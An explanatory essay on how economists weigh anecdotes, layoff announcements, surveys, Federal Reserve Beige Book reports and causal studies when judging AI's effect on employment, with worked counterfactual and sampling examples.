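# Anecdotes, Surveys and Causal Studies: How Economists Dispute the Evidence on AI and Employment

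## The question in dispute and the kinds of evidence

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, software that writes text and code on request has spread through offices, and people have argued about how it affects the number of jobs there. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%. Some economists take the gap between those figures as a sign that the warning was wrong, some think the effect is still too small or too recent to show up in a national rate, and many say that nobody yet has the evidence to tell.

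The question in dispute is how many jobs AI has removed, added or prevented, compared with what would have happened without it. A prevented job is one that a firm would have created without AI but did not, such as a trainee post dropped from next year's budget. Most of the difficulty comes from the comparison, because nobody can observe the world without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. Anyone who claims that AI caused a change in employment has to estimate it.

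An invented firm shows why. An insurance office starts using AI to draft its letters, and over the following year it goes from 100 workers to 90. Suppose the office also lost a large client that year and would have shrunk to 90 anyway: the effect of AI is then zero. If it would have kept all 100, AI removed ten jobs. If it would have grown to 105, the effect is a loss of 15, and five of those are hires that never happened, so there is no dismissed worker for anyone to count. And if a cheaper rival would have taken much of its business and left it with 80 people, then AI saved ten jobs at an office that cut ten. In symbols,

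$$\text{effect of AI} = E_{\text{with AI}} - E_{\text{without AI}}$$

where $E$ is employment at the end of the year. The first term is 90 in all four stories. The starting figure of 100 does not appear in the formula at all, which is why the ten lost jobs, taken alone, say nothing about cause.

National figures have the same problem. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Unemployment still fell by a tenth of a point because the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about 178,000. Rainey quotes one economist who called the figures "awesomely strong", since a shrinking pool of workers leaves few people to hire, and another who called them "shockingly weak". CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000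 jobs in November* (2026) linked the poor hiring to high interest rates and inflation. AI may even have added jobs that month, since Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing to grow by 13,000 jobs.

The monthly loss of 6,000 jobs is also too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Payroll employment has to change by about 122,000 to meet that standard, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs release. The shortfall of 96,000 against the forecast is below that threshold too.

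### From personal accounts to experiments

Personal accounts are the first evidence to appear. *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, published in Transformer, mentions that the writer's relative lost her job because "AI could do it worse for free". The Federal Reserve collects anecdotes more systematically in its Beige Book, a regular summary of what business contacts tell the central bank. Many of those contacts have said that even modest use of AI would let them leave some posts unfilled. Companies' layoff announcements are similar accounts and sometimes give a reason. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds them up each month by stated reason.

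Polls collect opinions, usually about the future and the whole economy. Firm surveys ask managers about their own companies, where they might be expected to know more. A single questionnaire can ask questions as different as how many people the firm employs, whether it uses AI, and how many jobs AI has eliminated.

Official household surveys are much larger and include almost no questions about opinions. The American survey reaches about 60,000 households a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also collects figures from the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together account for about 26% of payroll jobs.

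Administrative records are data that payroll, tax or unemployment insurance systems produce in their routine operation. They cover far more people than a survey can, and they often follow the same worker from month to month. The best-known American study of AI and jobs, by three Stanford researchers, uses payroll records.

Experiments come closest to observing a counterfactual. A randomised trial assigns the AI tool by chance, so the workers who don't get it show what would have happened to the others without it. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviewed such trials for a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026). He describes three, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, in which software developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. This is firm evidence about output per developer,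 but it doesn't settle the effect on employment, because a company could use the gain to produce the same software with about a fifth fewer developers, or keep everyone and produce more. Rinehart warns that gains on tasks do not automatically become measurable effects on firms or wages, and nobody has run a randomised trial across a whole economy.

### Asking for an outcome and asking for a cause

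The official unemployment rate is itself a survey result, so the dispute can't be described as surveys against hard data.

The unemployment rate is credible because interviewers ask people factual questions about work and job search, and a rule then classifies each person. They do not ask people whether they consider themselves unemployed or how the economy has affected them. A person counts as unemployed if they had no work in the reference week, were available for it, and had made specific efforts to find it in the previous four weeks (people waiting for recall from a layoff need not have searched). Such answers are outcome measures, which record a fact, such as having a job, but not the reason for it.

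The survey records a "reason for unemployment", but the categories describe how a person became unemployed, and none is for AI. In October 2026 about 3.2 million unemployed people had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 0.8 million had left a job, 2.3 million were returning to the labour force and 0.8 million were looking for their first job. A graduate who cannot find a first job is counted as a new entrant whether a chatbot took over the work, the employer ran short of money, or the opening never existed.

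An attribution question asks about cause, as in "How many positions has your company eliminated because of AI?" To answer it honestly, a manager has to estimate how many people the company would employ without AI, the same counterfactual that economists struggle to estimate with millions of records. She may be well placed to do this if she made the decision and remembers why, but she may also be guessing. Attribution questions can also be mistaken for factual ones. "Has your firm replaced workers with AI?" sounds as factual as "Does your firm use AI?", but it contains a causal claim.

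Researchers can also check outcome answers. Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares its employer survey with nearly complete job counts from unemployment insurance tax records, and over the past ten years the two have differed by 0.2% on average. Attribution answers have no equivalent check, because tax records can't show how many jobs would exist without AI. Most economists on either side accept surveys as a way to count the employed. They disagree mainly about how much weight, if any, to give answers about cause.

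### Exposure, adoption and the comparison of groups

Researchers who distrust attribution questions try to infer the cause from outcomes. Nearly all of them start from AI exposure, a score for how far an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with AI. Translators score high, for example, and roofers score low. Adoption is the use of AI by a worker or a firm, and it can be low where exposure is high, as when a hospital forbids its translators to use AI. In *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that the usual scores measure whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely and how fast it is. They also find it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers, since a tool that does part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable.

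Researchers also use panel data, which follow the same workers, firms or occupations over time. Without a panel, a fall in average headcount between two years might mean only that the second sample happened to contain smaller firms. A panel rules out that explanation, but researchers must still estimate what would have happened without AI.

The usual way to find it is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's programmers go from 1,000 to 940 after AI tools arrive, while its electricians go from 1,000 to 980. The calculation is

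$$(940 - 1000) - (980 - 1000) = -60 + 20 = -40$$

Electricians, who had little exposure to AI, lost 20 jobs. The method assumes that programmers would also have lost 20 without AI, and attributes the other 40 jobs they lost to AI.

This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed alike without AI, which economists call parallel trends. The assumption fails if there is a confounder, meaning another cause that affects the exposed group at the same time. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. If higher rates hurt software companies more than building firms, they caused some or all of the 40. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together in the years before AI. A long shared history makes the assumption easier to believe but cannot prove it, because a confounder that arrives in the same months as the technology doesn't appear in the earlier data.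 The choice between exposure and adoption also matters, because a comparison that groups workers by exposure counts a programmer as affected even if her employer has never bought an AI tool.

### What economists expect, and who stands where

Several polls have asked economists about AI and jobs, and their answers vary a good deal with the wording of the question. Furman (2026), *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June, is part of the most quoted of these polls, a panel of 16 economists. One of the 16, Bharat Chandar, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that eight said AI would bring no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and two a net gain (the sixteenth seems not to have answered). The five who expected a loss were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers.

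The split means less than it appears to. The question gave no time horizon, so Chandar chose about 50 years, and he took "jobs" to mean the share of prime-age adults who work or look for work. He expects that share to fall mostly because AI will make people rich enough to work less, which is not what a newspaper reader would usually understand by "net job loss". He also suspects that colleagues who answered "no change" meant a very small or very uncertain change.

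Other polls asked about a fixed period and got different patterns. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked leading US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of the answers were "uncertain", a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. Two of the panel, Erik Hurst and James Stock, thought unemployment was the wrong measure, because workers displaced by a technology tend to leave the labour force and are then no longer counted as unemployed. The job site Indeed surveyed about 120 economists and other experts about the next year. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected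 no effect, though some of the panel skipped the AI questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Part of that fall comes from an ageing population, so the figure does not isolate the effect of AI. All of these polls concern the future rather than what AI has done so far.

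In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) divides the wider debate into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade; Tawil places Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek in this camp. The "patient", who include Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect change to take several decades, slowed by unreliable systems and the work of reorganising firms around them. The "excited" think AI will create more work than it destroys. Steven Kaplan, an economist on the Clark Center panel, expressed a mild version of that view, writing that he expected higher productivity to bring more employment over time.

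These camps differ over the future, and knowing someone's camp is a poor guide to how they read the evidence to date. Acemoglu expects change to come slowly but was still among the five who expected a net loss. Amodei and Peter McCrory both work at Anthropic, where McCrory is head of economics. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. His statement is compatible with Amodei's forecast because it covers only the record so far.

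A New York Times article carried by the San Juan Daily Star in April 2026 described economists as still seeing little sign of disruption from AI but beginning to take the prospect seriously. In July a group of economists issued a public statement that, according to Fortune (2026), made no predictions and demanded better data. Nela Richardson, who has unusually good information on American payrolls as chief economist of the payroll company ADP, has called much of the public debate over AI and employment "guesswork".

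## The case against layoff announcements and press accounts

Some economists give almost no weight to companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. Oxford Economics, a British forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that firms did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected some of them of making ordinary layoffs look better by attributing them to AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. In an analysis published the same year by Brookings, a Washington think tank, the economist Jed Kolko advised caution about any research that draws on companies' own statements about AI. News stories about AI layoffs usually take their number from a single monthly count.

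### How Challenger builds its count

Companies pay Challenger, Gray & Christmas to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Its monthly count covers the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. These cuts are only planned, so some of the people in the total will take early retirement or a buyout, some will leave years later, and some may never leave because the company changes its mind. The firm began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023.

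Employers announced 1,206,374 job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for 54,836 of them, or 4.5%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). They cited market and economic conditions for 253,206. The firm's 28 categories add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under one reason even where the decision had several. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. "Technological Update (possibly AI)" holds another 20,219 cuts, which would raise the AI figure by more than a third if counted as AI cuts, and the 133,611 cuts under "Restructuring" could have been made for almost any reason.

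The 2026 figures are much higher and very uneven. The table combines the firm's annual report with the monthly totals in two articles from the trade publication Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The row for August to October was calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI share |
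|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers cited AI for about 16,000 job cuts a month through July, about 2,900 a month from August through October, and 21,000 in November. AI's capabilities did not fall and rise with these figures. A few large companies can move the total, and they announce cuts when it suits their budgets and investors, so the monthly changes are a very poor guide to how fast AI is replacing workers.

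AI's share of announced cuts is misleading in a different way, because it also rises when other cuts fall. It went from 4.5% in 2025 to about 21% over the first eleven months of 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from the same months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell 41%. About 60% of that fall was in government, where "DOGE Actions", the Trump administration's reductions of the federal workforce and its contractors, had accounted for 293,753 cuts in 2025. Without those cuts, AI's share for 2025 would have been 6%.

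Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Sarah Dong, a strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, with about 1,200 in the last month. Challenger's total from 2023 to the end of October 2026 was about 193,000. The totals presumably differ because the two organisations made different decisions about which layoffs to count as AI-related. Neither checks whether the reasons companies give are true.

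That limitation tends to disappear as the figure is repeated. In its annual report, Challenger writes that employers "cited" AI, and in the next sentence that AI "has been responsible for" the 54,836 cuts. Communicate Online's *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (2025) presents the reason companies gave as the cause.

### Why there is an example for every theory

The sceptics' most effective argument is that AI cuts are small relative to total layoffs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), US employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million people in July 2026 and hired 5.1 million, while 3.1 million quit. The 20,992 AI cuts in November, a high month, would be about 1.2% of July's layoffs. Goldman's figure of 208,000, which covers three and a half years, equals about four days of US layoffs at July's rate.

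With so many layoffs and hires each month, almost any theory will have examples. If one layoff in a thousand had some peculiar cause, such as a quarrel between the owners, there would still be 1,700 cases a month, more than fifty a day, and a journalist could easily find true stories about them. Someone who believes that AI creates work has 5.1 million hires a month to pick from. Hardly anybody denies that some people have lost their jobs to AI, but examples of them don't show whether there are many.

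In autumn 2026, a reporter could have written an honest article supporting either story from events in finance and insurance alone. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that vacancies rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. A month later, insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, the most Challenger had ever recorded for them in one month, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own cuts.

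The comparison with total layoffs is poor evidence that AI's effect is small, though its users don't always mention this. Challenger's count of cuts for all reasons averaged about 63,000 a month in 2026, less than 4% of the layoffs in the government survey. Most layoffs come with no press release or published reason, so AI could be behind more or fewer of them than the announcements suggest.

Total layoffs may also be the wrong comparison, because most of them are ordinary turnover, which hiring offsets. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations for October, where separations include quits and retirements as well as layoffs. Hires exceeded separations by only about 200,000. A loss of 21,000 jobs every month would matter on that scale if nothing offset it, but the announcements can't establish such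 a loss because they leave out hires.

### Who chooses the examples

Kolko suspects a "narrator's bias" in which of the 1.7 million layoffs become news and how they are reported. A decade ago, people expected automation to threaten routine jobs in factories and offices, and the researchers and reporters who described this did not feel threatened themselves. Today researchers, journalists and consultants can easily see how AI might do their own work, and Kolko thinks this may affect how they interpret the evidence and how alarming they make it sound.

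He offers this as a possibility and does not measure it. A laid-off copywriter is plausibly more likely than a laid-off warehouse clerk to know a journalist or to write an essay about losing her job. The bias could also run the other way, since a reporter who has watched a chatbot invent a quotation may conclude too quickly that no employer would rely on one. Either way, published stories are not a random sample, and adding more of them doesn't correct the selection bias.

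Kolko also warns of a "streetlamp bias", meaning that early research goes where data already exist. He means published research, but the description also fits layoff announcements well. They include a date, a number and a company's name, whereas a firm that decides not to hire two trainees doesn't announce it. *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues as one of its main objections that even honest announcements miss changes in hiring within the same company, as well as AI's effects on rival firms and new businesses.

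This may be the most serious omission at present. Irwin puts the October layoff rate at 1% of employment, near its historic low, while the same white-collar fields have had weak job creation for several years. If firms are using AI mainly to avoid replacing people who leave, layoff counts will miss most of the effect on employment. Kolko cites work by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale on employment by occupation, a measure that would at least reflect jobs that firms stopped filling.

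### Why a company would name AI, or avoid naming it

AI washing is the practice of attributing layoffs to AI when they have other causes. Companies have a motive to do this, according to Oxford Economics, because attributing cuts to AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or over-hiring. Kolko adds that executives now face constant questions about how they will use AI to save money, which gives them a reason to link all kinds of decisions to it. In his example, a chief executive can announce an AI layoff with some pride, but would have to admit a mistake to say the company over-hired after the pandemic.

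The two explanations can also both be true of the same cut. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, attributed the technology industry's 2025 layoffs to both a fast move to AI and a decade of over-hiring. His firm's table, however, lists each cut under only one reason.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that some firms used to announce "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, because news of layoffs raised share prices. Investors eventually noticed, and share prices stopped rising on such news. This history supports the sceptics by showing that companies have shaped layoff announcements for the market. But investors may also learn to ignore AI washing, which would weaken the motive for it. Oxford Economics wrote only that it suspects some firms of AI washing. Comparing share prices after AI layoffs and after other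 layoffs would test the motive more directly.

Companies also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. A firm that tells its staff it has replaced their colleagues with software may lose the cooperation of the people it needs to make the software work, and it may attract hostile customers or politicians, so "restructuring" is a safer word. FAI's article makes the general point that companies have incentives both to over-report and to under-report. If every company exaggerated, the reported total would be an upper limit on the true number of AI layoffs. With errors in both directions, the total could be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing how common each kind of error is.

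The timing of layoffs can also obscure their cause. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A firm that could have used software to run its billing department with half the staff since 2025 might wait until sales fall in 2027 to dismiss the other half. The slump would explain why the dismissals came that year, and the software would explain why the jobs don't come back when sales recover. The firm could truthfully announce either reason, so a sceptic who finds falling sales behind an "AI layoff" has not shown that AI had nothing to do with it.

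### A plan that runs to 2030

Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company based in Ohio, shows how hard it is to test a company's stated reason for layoffs. In November 2026 it announced that, partly because of AI, it planned to have between 20% and 30% fewer people working in product supply by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble's plan may well account for most of both increases. If Challenger put the whole plan under AI, it also accounts for most of the month's 20,992 AI cuts, and for much of the news that AI layoffs were back.

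P&G's statement is a forecast. Cappelli advises people to read past the headline in such cases, because companies have often written only that they expect AI to cover the work: "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." Nobody can yet verify or refute the claim that AI does these jobs at P&G.

The forecast also combines AI with other automation. Product supply is the side of the company that makes and ships its goods, where machines have been replacing people for generations, and P&G would surely have automated some of these jobs without the recent advances in AI. Only the reduction beyond that is an effect of AI. Andy Challenger didn't separate the two either when he attributed part of November's increase to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI".

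P&G may dismiss fewer people than its planned reduction suggests, because some staff will leave on their own. Americans quit their jobs at a rate of 2.1% a month in October, by Irwin's figures, and at that rate more than a fifth of a workforce would leave in a year. Long-serving factory staff quit much less often, but four years of resignations and retirements could still cover a good part of a 20% reduction. Much of the effect would then fall on people whom P&G never hires, although Challenger has already counted the whole reduction as job cuts.

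The company's statement may be honest, but economists can't use it to work out how many jobs AI removed in November 2026. It describes a plan for 2030 that several technologies and a good deal of ordinary turnover will help to fulfil.

### What doubt about a motive can prove

An executive who wants to impress investors will cite AI as the reason for layoffs whether or not it is the real one, so the incentive to cite it does not show that the claim is false. The claim's value as evidence depends on how often companies cite AI truthfully and how often they do so falsely.

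Take 1,000 job cuts, of which AI really caused 100. Suppose companies admit it in 60 of those cases and conceal it in 40, and that they falsely cite AI for 5% of the other 900, which is 45. The public count is then 105, very close to the truth, although 45 of its entries are wrong and 40 true cases are missing. The chance that AI caused a cut for which the company cited it is

$$\frac{60}{60 + 45} \approx 57\%$$

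If AI washing were four times as common, companies would falsely cite AI for 20% of the other cuts, or 180. The count would rise to 240, more than double the true number, and the chance that AI really caused a cut attributed to it would fall to 60 in 240, or 25%. That is low, but still higher than the 10% chance for a cut picked at random. Citations would be uninformative only if companies cited AI at the same rate for cuts it didn't cause as for cuts it did. The sceptics have given good reasons to think that false citations are common, but they have not shown that they are that common.

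Oxford Economics proposed a test that does not depend on motives. If AI were replacing workers at scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and generally it wasn't. This is a reasonable argument against mass replacement, though Oxford conceded that productivity gains from new technologies often take years to appear. But the test reveals little about the layoff announcements. The October turnover figures imply about 159 million American jobs, so if AI had taken over all 54,836 jobs in Challenger's 2025 count with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03%, too little to detect in national statistics.

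As a related reason for doubt, Wilkins cites a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI work 90 minutes longer a day than those who don't. The finding is consistent with AI adding work, but also with remaining staff doing the jobs of dismissed colleagues.

In January, Oxford pointed out that employers blamed market and economic conditions for about four times as many job cuts as AI, but that comparison is now out of date. In November 2026, employers blamed those conditions for 25,107 cuts and AI for 20,992. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, still told Human Resources Director in October that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Her claim is based on evidence other than layoff announcements, so it can be right whether or not individual companies are telling the truth.

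Some attributions are much easier to check than others, so dismissing them all throws away the good ones. According to the October article in Human Resources Director, a plan looks like plain cost cutting when it can't name the work that AI will change. A company that says which task the software has taken over is more credible, because its claim can be checked against its own records and the accounts of former employees and customers. Magrini advises firms to define the problem first, choose measures of success and compare the results with the existing way of working. This is management advice, but a firm that followed it would have a before-and-after record that an auditor or researcher could examine.

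Andy Challenger described a large company whose AI systems, built on its employee handbook and benefits data, now answer questions that staff used to bring to human resources. The company could check this by counting the questions that still reach a person. But in his account, the automation didn't lead to layoffs, because the human resources staff used the time saved for longer conversations with employees about their careers.

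## The case for individual accounts as early evidence

The case for individual accounts rests on the claim that people inside firms notice some changes months before statistics could show them, and others that no statistic records. The accounts don't have to measure how many jobs AI has removed. Andy Challenger's human resources story, for example, doesn't belong in a count of layoffs, but an economist can still learn from it how software may take over a task without changing the number of staff.

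### Faster and closer than the statistics

Individual accounts can be available sooner than official figures. The government published its count of May 2026's job openings on 30 June, according to CFI.co's *AI and the US Workforce* (2026), whereas the Federal Reserve's Beige Book of 2 September drew on conversations held up to 24 August. During the US government shutdown of October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also had to postpone releases, and Saphir suggested in *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says* that the Fed's policymakers might rely on the Beige Book more than usual. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said that month that "anecdotes become data" and argued that a new story often comes up in conversations before it appears in the data.

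A delay of a month would matter little if the figures then settled the question, but for narrow groups they often can't. The 60,000 households in the official survey are about one in 2,200 of the national total. Suppose an occupation has 200,000 people in their early twenties, either working or looking for work. The survey would reach about 90 of them. If 5% are unemployed, the standard error of that estimate is

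$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{90}} \approx 0.023$$

which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Unemployment in the group could nearly double, and one month's survey could not distinguish the rise from chance. Researchers can pool a year of surveys, but then they have to wait a year.

Conversations can pick up something this rare. Suppose one firm in twenty has stopped hiring juniors because of AI, and a researcher talks to 60 firms chosen at random. The chance that she meets at least one such firm is

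$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

That firm's account, if true, shows that at least one employer does this. But she would also be almost certain to hear of a case if one firm in five had stopped hiring juniors, so a single account hardly helps her tell whether the practice is rare or common. To judge how common it is, she has to count how many of the 60 firms report it and know how she chose them.

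### The vacancy that nobody posts

Monthly job totals don't show whether a firm decided not to advertise a post or never wanted to create one. Recruiters are better placed to tell the difference. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026) for October, contacts in IT staffing said that AI was not causing layoffs but was "dampening the creation of new jobs". CFI.co reported that some firms in the Atlanta Fed's District were letting headcounts fall gradually through attrition and "minimal backfilling of roles". In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of research from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), human resources executives say they see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hires than in dismissals.

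Economists can test whether firms are dismissing people or posting fewer vacancies. If firms were dismissing people in AI-exposed occupations, workers there would lose jobs faster than before, whereas if firms were posting fewer vacancies, workers would lose jobs at the old rate but take longer to find new ones. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed paper, Kaymak (2026) found that people in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster. Their unemployment had also risen more than other people's since late 2022, especially among the young.

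That fits the staffing contacts' account of how hiring weakened. It doesn't confirm that AI was the reason, since higher interest rates could also have frozen hiring in those occupations. Economists also disagree about whether the exposed occupations did worse. SIEPR, using exposure scores from 2021, puts the rise in unemployment since 2022 at 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 for the least exposed fifth.

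Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, described a different mechanism to analysts in July 2026. He said the bank had cut jobs by 30% or 40% in "discrete areas" and had offered most of the affected workers jobs elsewhere. He was speaking to investors, who like to hear about savings. But if his account is accurate, AI can shrink a team by a third while the bank's total employment barely changes, and a researcher who followed only that total would miss the effect.

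### How the Federal Reserve uses its contacts

The Beige Book is the most organised use of such accounts. Eight times a year, the twelve regional Reserve Banks gather information through reports from their directors, interviews and online questionnaires, and the Fed publishes the results two weeks before it sets interest rates. According to the August 2026 edition of the Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book*, the Banks try to assemble a varied group of contacts who can report accurately, rather than choosing them at random. The Fed hopes the reports will help it spot trends that "may not be readily apparent in the available economic data".

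The Beige Book doesn't name its contacts, so a firm can't lift its share price by telling the Fed that AI caused its hiring freeze, which removes much of the motive for AI washing. Contacts may still be wrong about their own firms. Most of the Atlanta Fed's contacts in July 2026 expected no significant AI-related cuts in the near term, and CFI.co suggests discounting such predictions by firms that they will hold back.

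Beige Book contacts were talking about AI and hiring well before the press commonly covered the subject. Sutherland's *A Beige Book Turning Point* collects the passages. In April 2023, some contacts had already begun to use AI "in lieu of hiring for certain professional positions". In October 2025, some employers attributed lower headcounts to weak demand, uncertainty and investment in AI. The national summary a month later, in the Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2025), included reports of a few firms where AI had replaced entry-level positions or made existing staff productive enough to curb hiring.

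The 2026 editions of the Beige Book give a mixed picture of AI's effect on jobs. In July, the San Francisco Fed's *Twelfth District Beige Book* (2026) reported that employers mostly kept headcounts level and continued to invest in AI. In the August edition, Districts reported both positive and negative effects of AI on the demand for labour. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by October, firms in five of the twelve Districts had reduced staff through attrition, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs after productivity gains from AI. Most Districts still saw little or no net change in employment, and trend's *Beige Book* (2026) reports a slight rise in the November edition.

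"Five of twelve Districts" is a weak measurement, because a handful of firms can put a District on the list and the total would also rise if Reserve Bank staff began to ask about AI more often. If the Banks put the same question to the same contacts every time, a change in the answers would be informative even though the contacts aren't representative, because a constant bias cancels out between editions. Readers of the published text can't tell whether the Banks do this.

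Researchers have tested whether the Beige Book anticipates the economy as a whole, with fairly encouraging results. In a 2002 paper, Nathan Balke and D'Ann Petersen converted its descriptions into numerical scores and found that the scores held information about current growth that private forecasts lacked, and some about the following quarter. A 2024 Cleveland Fed study used software to score the text back to 1970 and found that differences between Districts helped forecast recessions. A less favorable assessment from 1999, linked from the Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Archive*, describes the Beige Book in its title as "a better mirror than crystal ball".

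This record is a reason to trust contacts who say that hiring is slowing, because researchers can compare decades of such reports with later growth figures. It gives much less reason to trust them when they say that AI is the cause, because researchers have no similar way to check those explanations.

### Asking employers why

A well-known use of interviews in labour economics is Truman Bewley's study of why employers seldom cut pay when unemployment is high, even though many people would then accept lower wages. Economists had several theories that fitted the wage data about equally well, so during the recession of the early 1990s Bewley, an economist at Yale, interviewed more than 300 people in the north-eastern United States. They were mainly managers, but also included union leaders and advisers to the unemployed. He published the results in *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999).

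Managers told Bewley that a pay cut would damage the morale of everyone who stayed, and that the best people might leave. Layoffs hurt morale too, they said, but the workers with the most reason for resentment were then gone. These accounts counted against some respected theories, including one in which employers keep pay high so that workers will fear dismissal. Bewley didn't choose his interviewees at random, so his interviews can't establish what share of firms reason this way. But they gave economists a reason to take morale seriously where wage data alone were not enough to choose between theories.

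His method suits the question of AI and hiring well, because he too was asking why firms did not do something. Payroll records can show that a firm hired no trainees this year, but only someone at the firm can say whether anyone proposed hiring them and what the objection was. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the three Stanford researchers behind the payroll study, told the online magazine Big Think that the difficulty of cutting pay may also explain why AI seemed to affect employment and not income. It is easier for a manager not to hire somebody than to tell a current employee that her pay will fall by 10%.

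### The graduate job market of 2025

On 30 April 2025 The Atlantic published Derek Thompson's article "Something Alarming is Happening to the Job Market". A month later Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that the AI "job apocalypse" might already have arrived for some recent graduates. The Stanford study, released in late August, found falling employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations. Going by these dates alone, the accounts seem to have come before the data.

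The journalists wrote before the analysis was published but after the decline had begun. SIEPR reports that once the Stanford team controlled for other influences, the fall in entry-level employment was not notable until 2024, so it was already in the payroll records when the articles appeared. The articles also weren't purely anecdotal, since Thompson started from official unemployment figures for recent graduates and offered AI as one of three possible explanations. The Beige Book contacts of April 2023 have a better claim to being early, but their account is a single sentence, and it also mentions firms that automated jobs they were struggling to fill, which is hardly a loss of jobs.

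Explanations other than AI also fit these accounts. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell between the two events. Companies had over-hired during the pandemic. Remote work may have made novices less attractive, because people learn a job more slowly away from their colleagues. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, a rise consistent with all of these explanations. A graduate with a hundred unanswered applications can report that jobs are scarce, but she can't tell why employers didn't reply.

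An account favours one explanation over others only if it includes a detail that the others don't predict. A technology executive told Roose that his company had stopped hiring software engineers below mid-level because AI coding tools could do the junior work. Higher interest rates alone would not explain why the company cut junior hiring in particular. Remote work might, so it would help to know whether the company changed its policy when staff began working from home or when it bought the tools.

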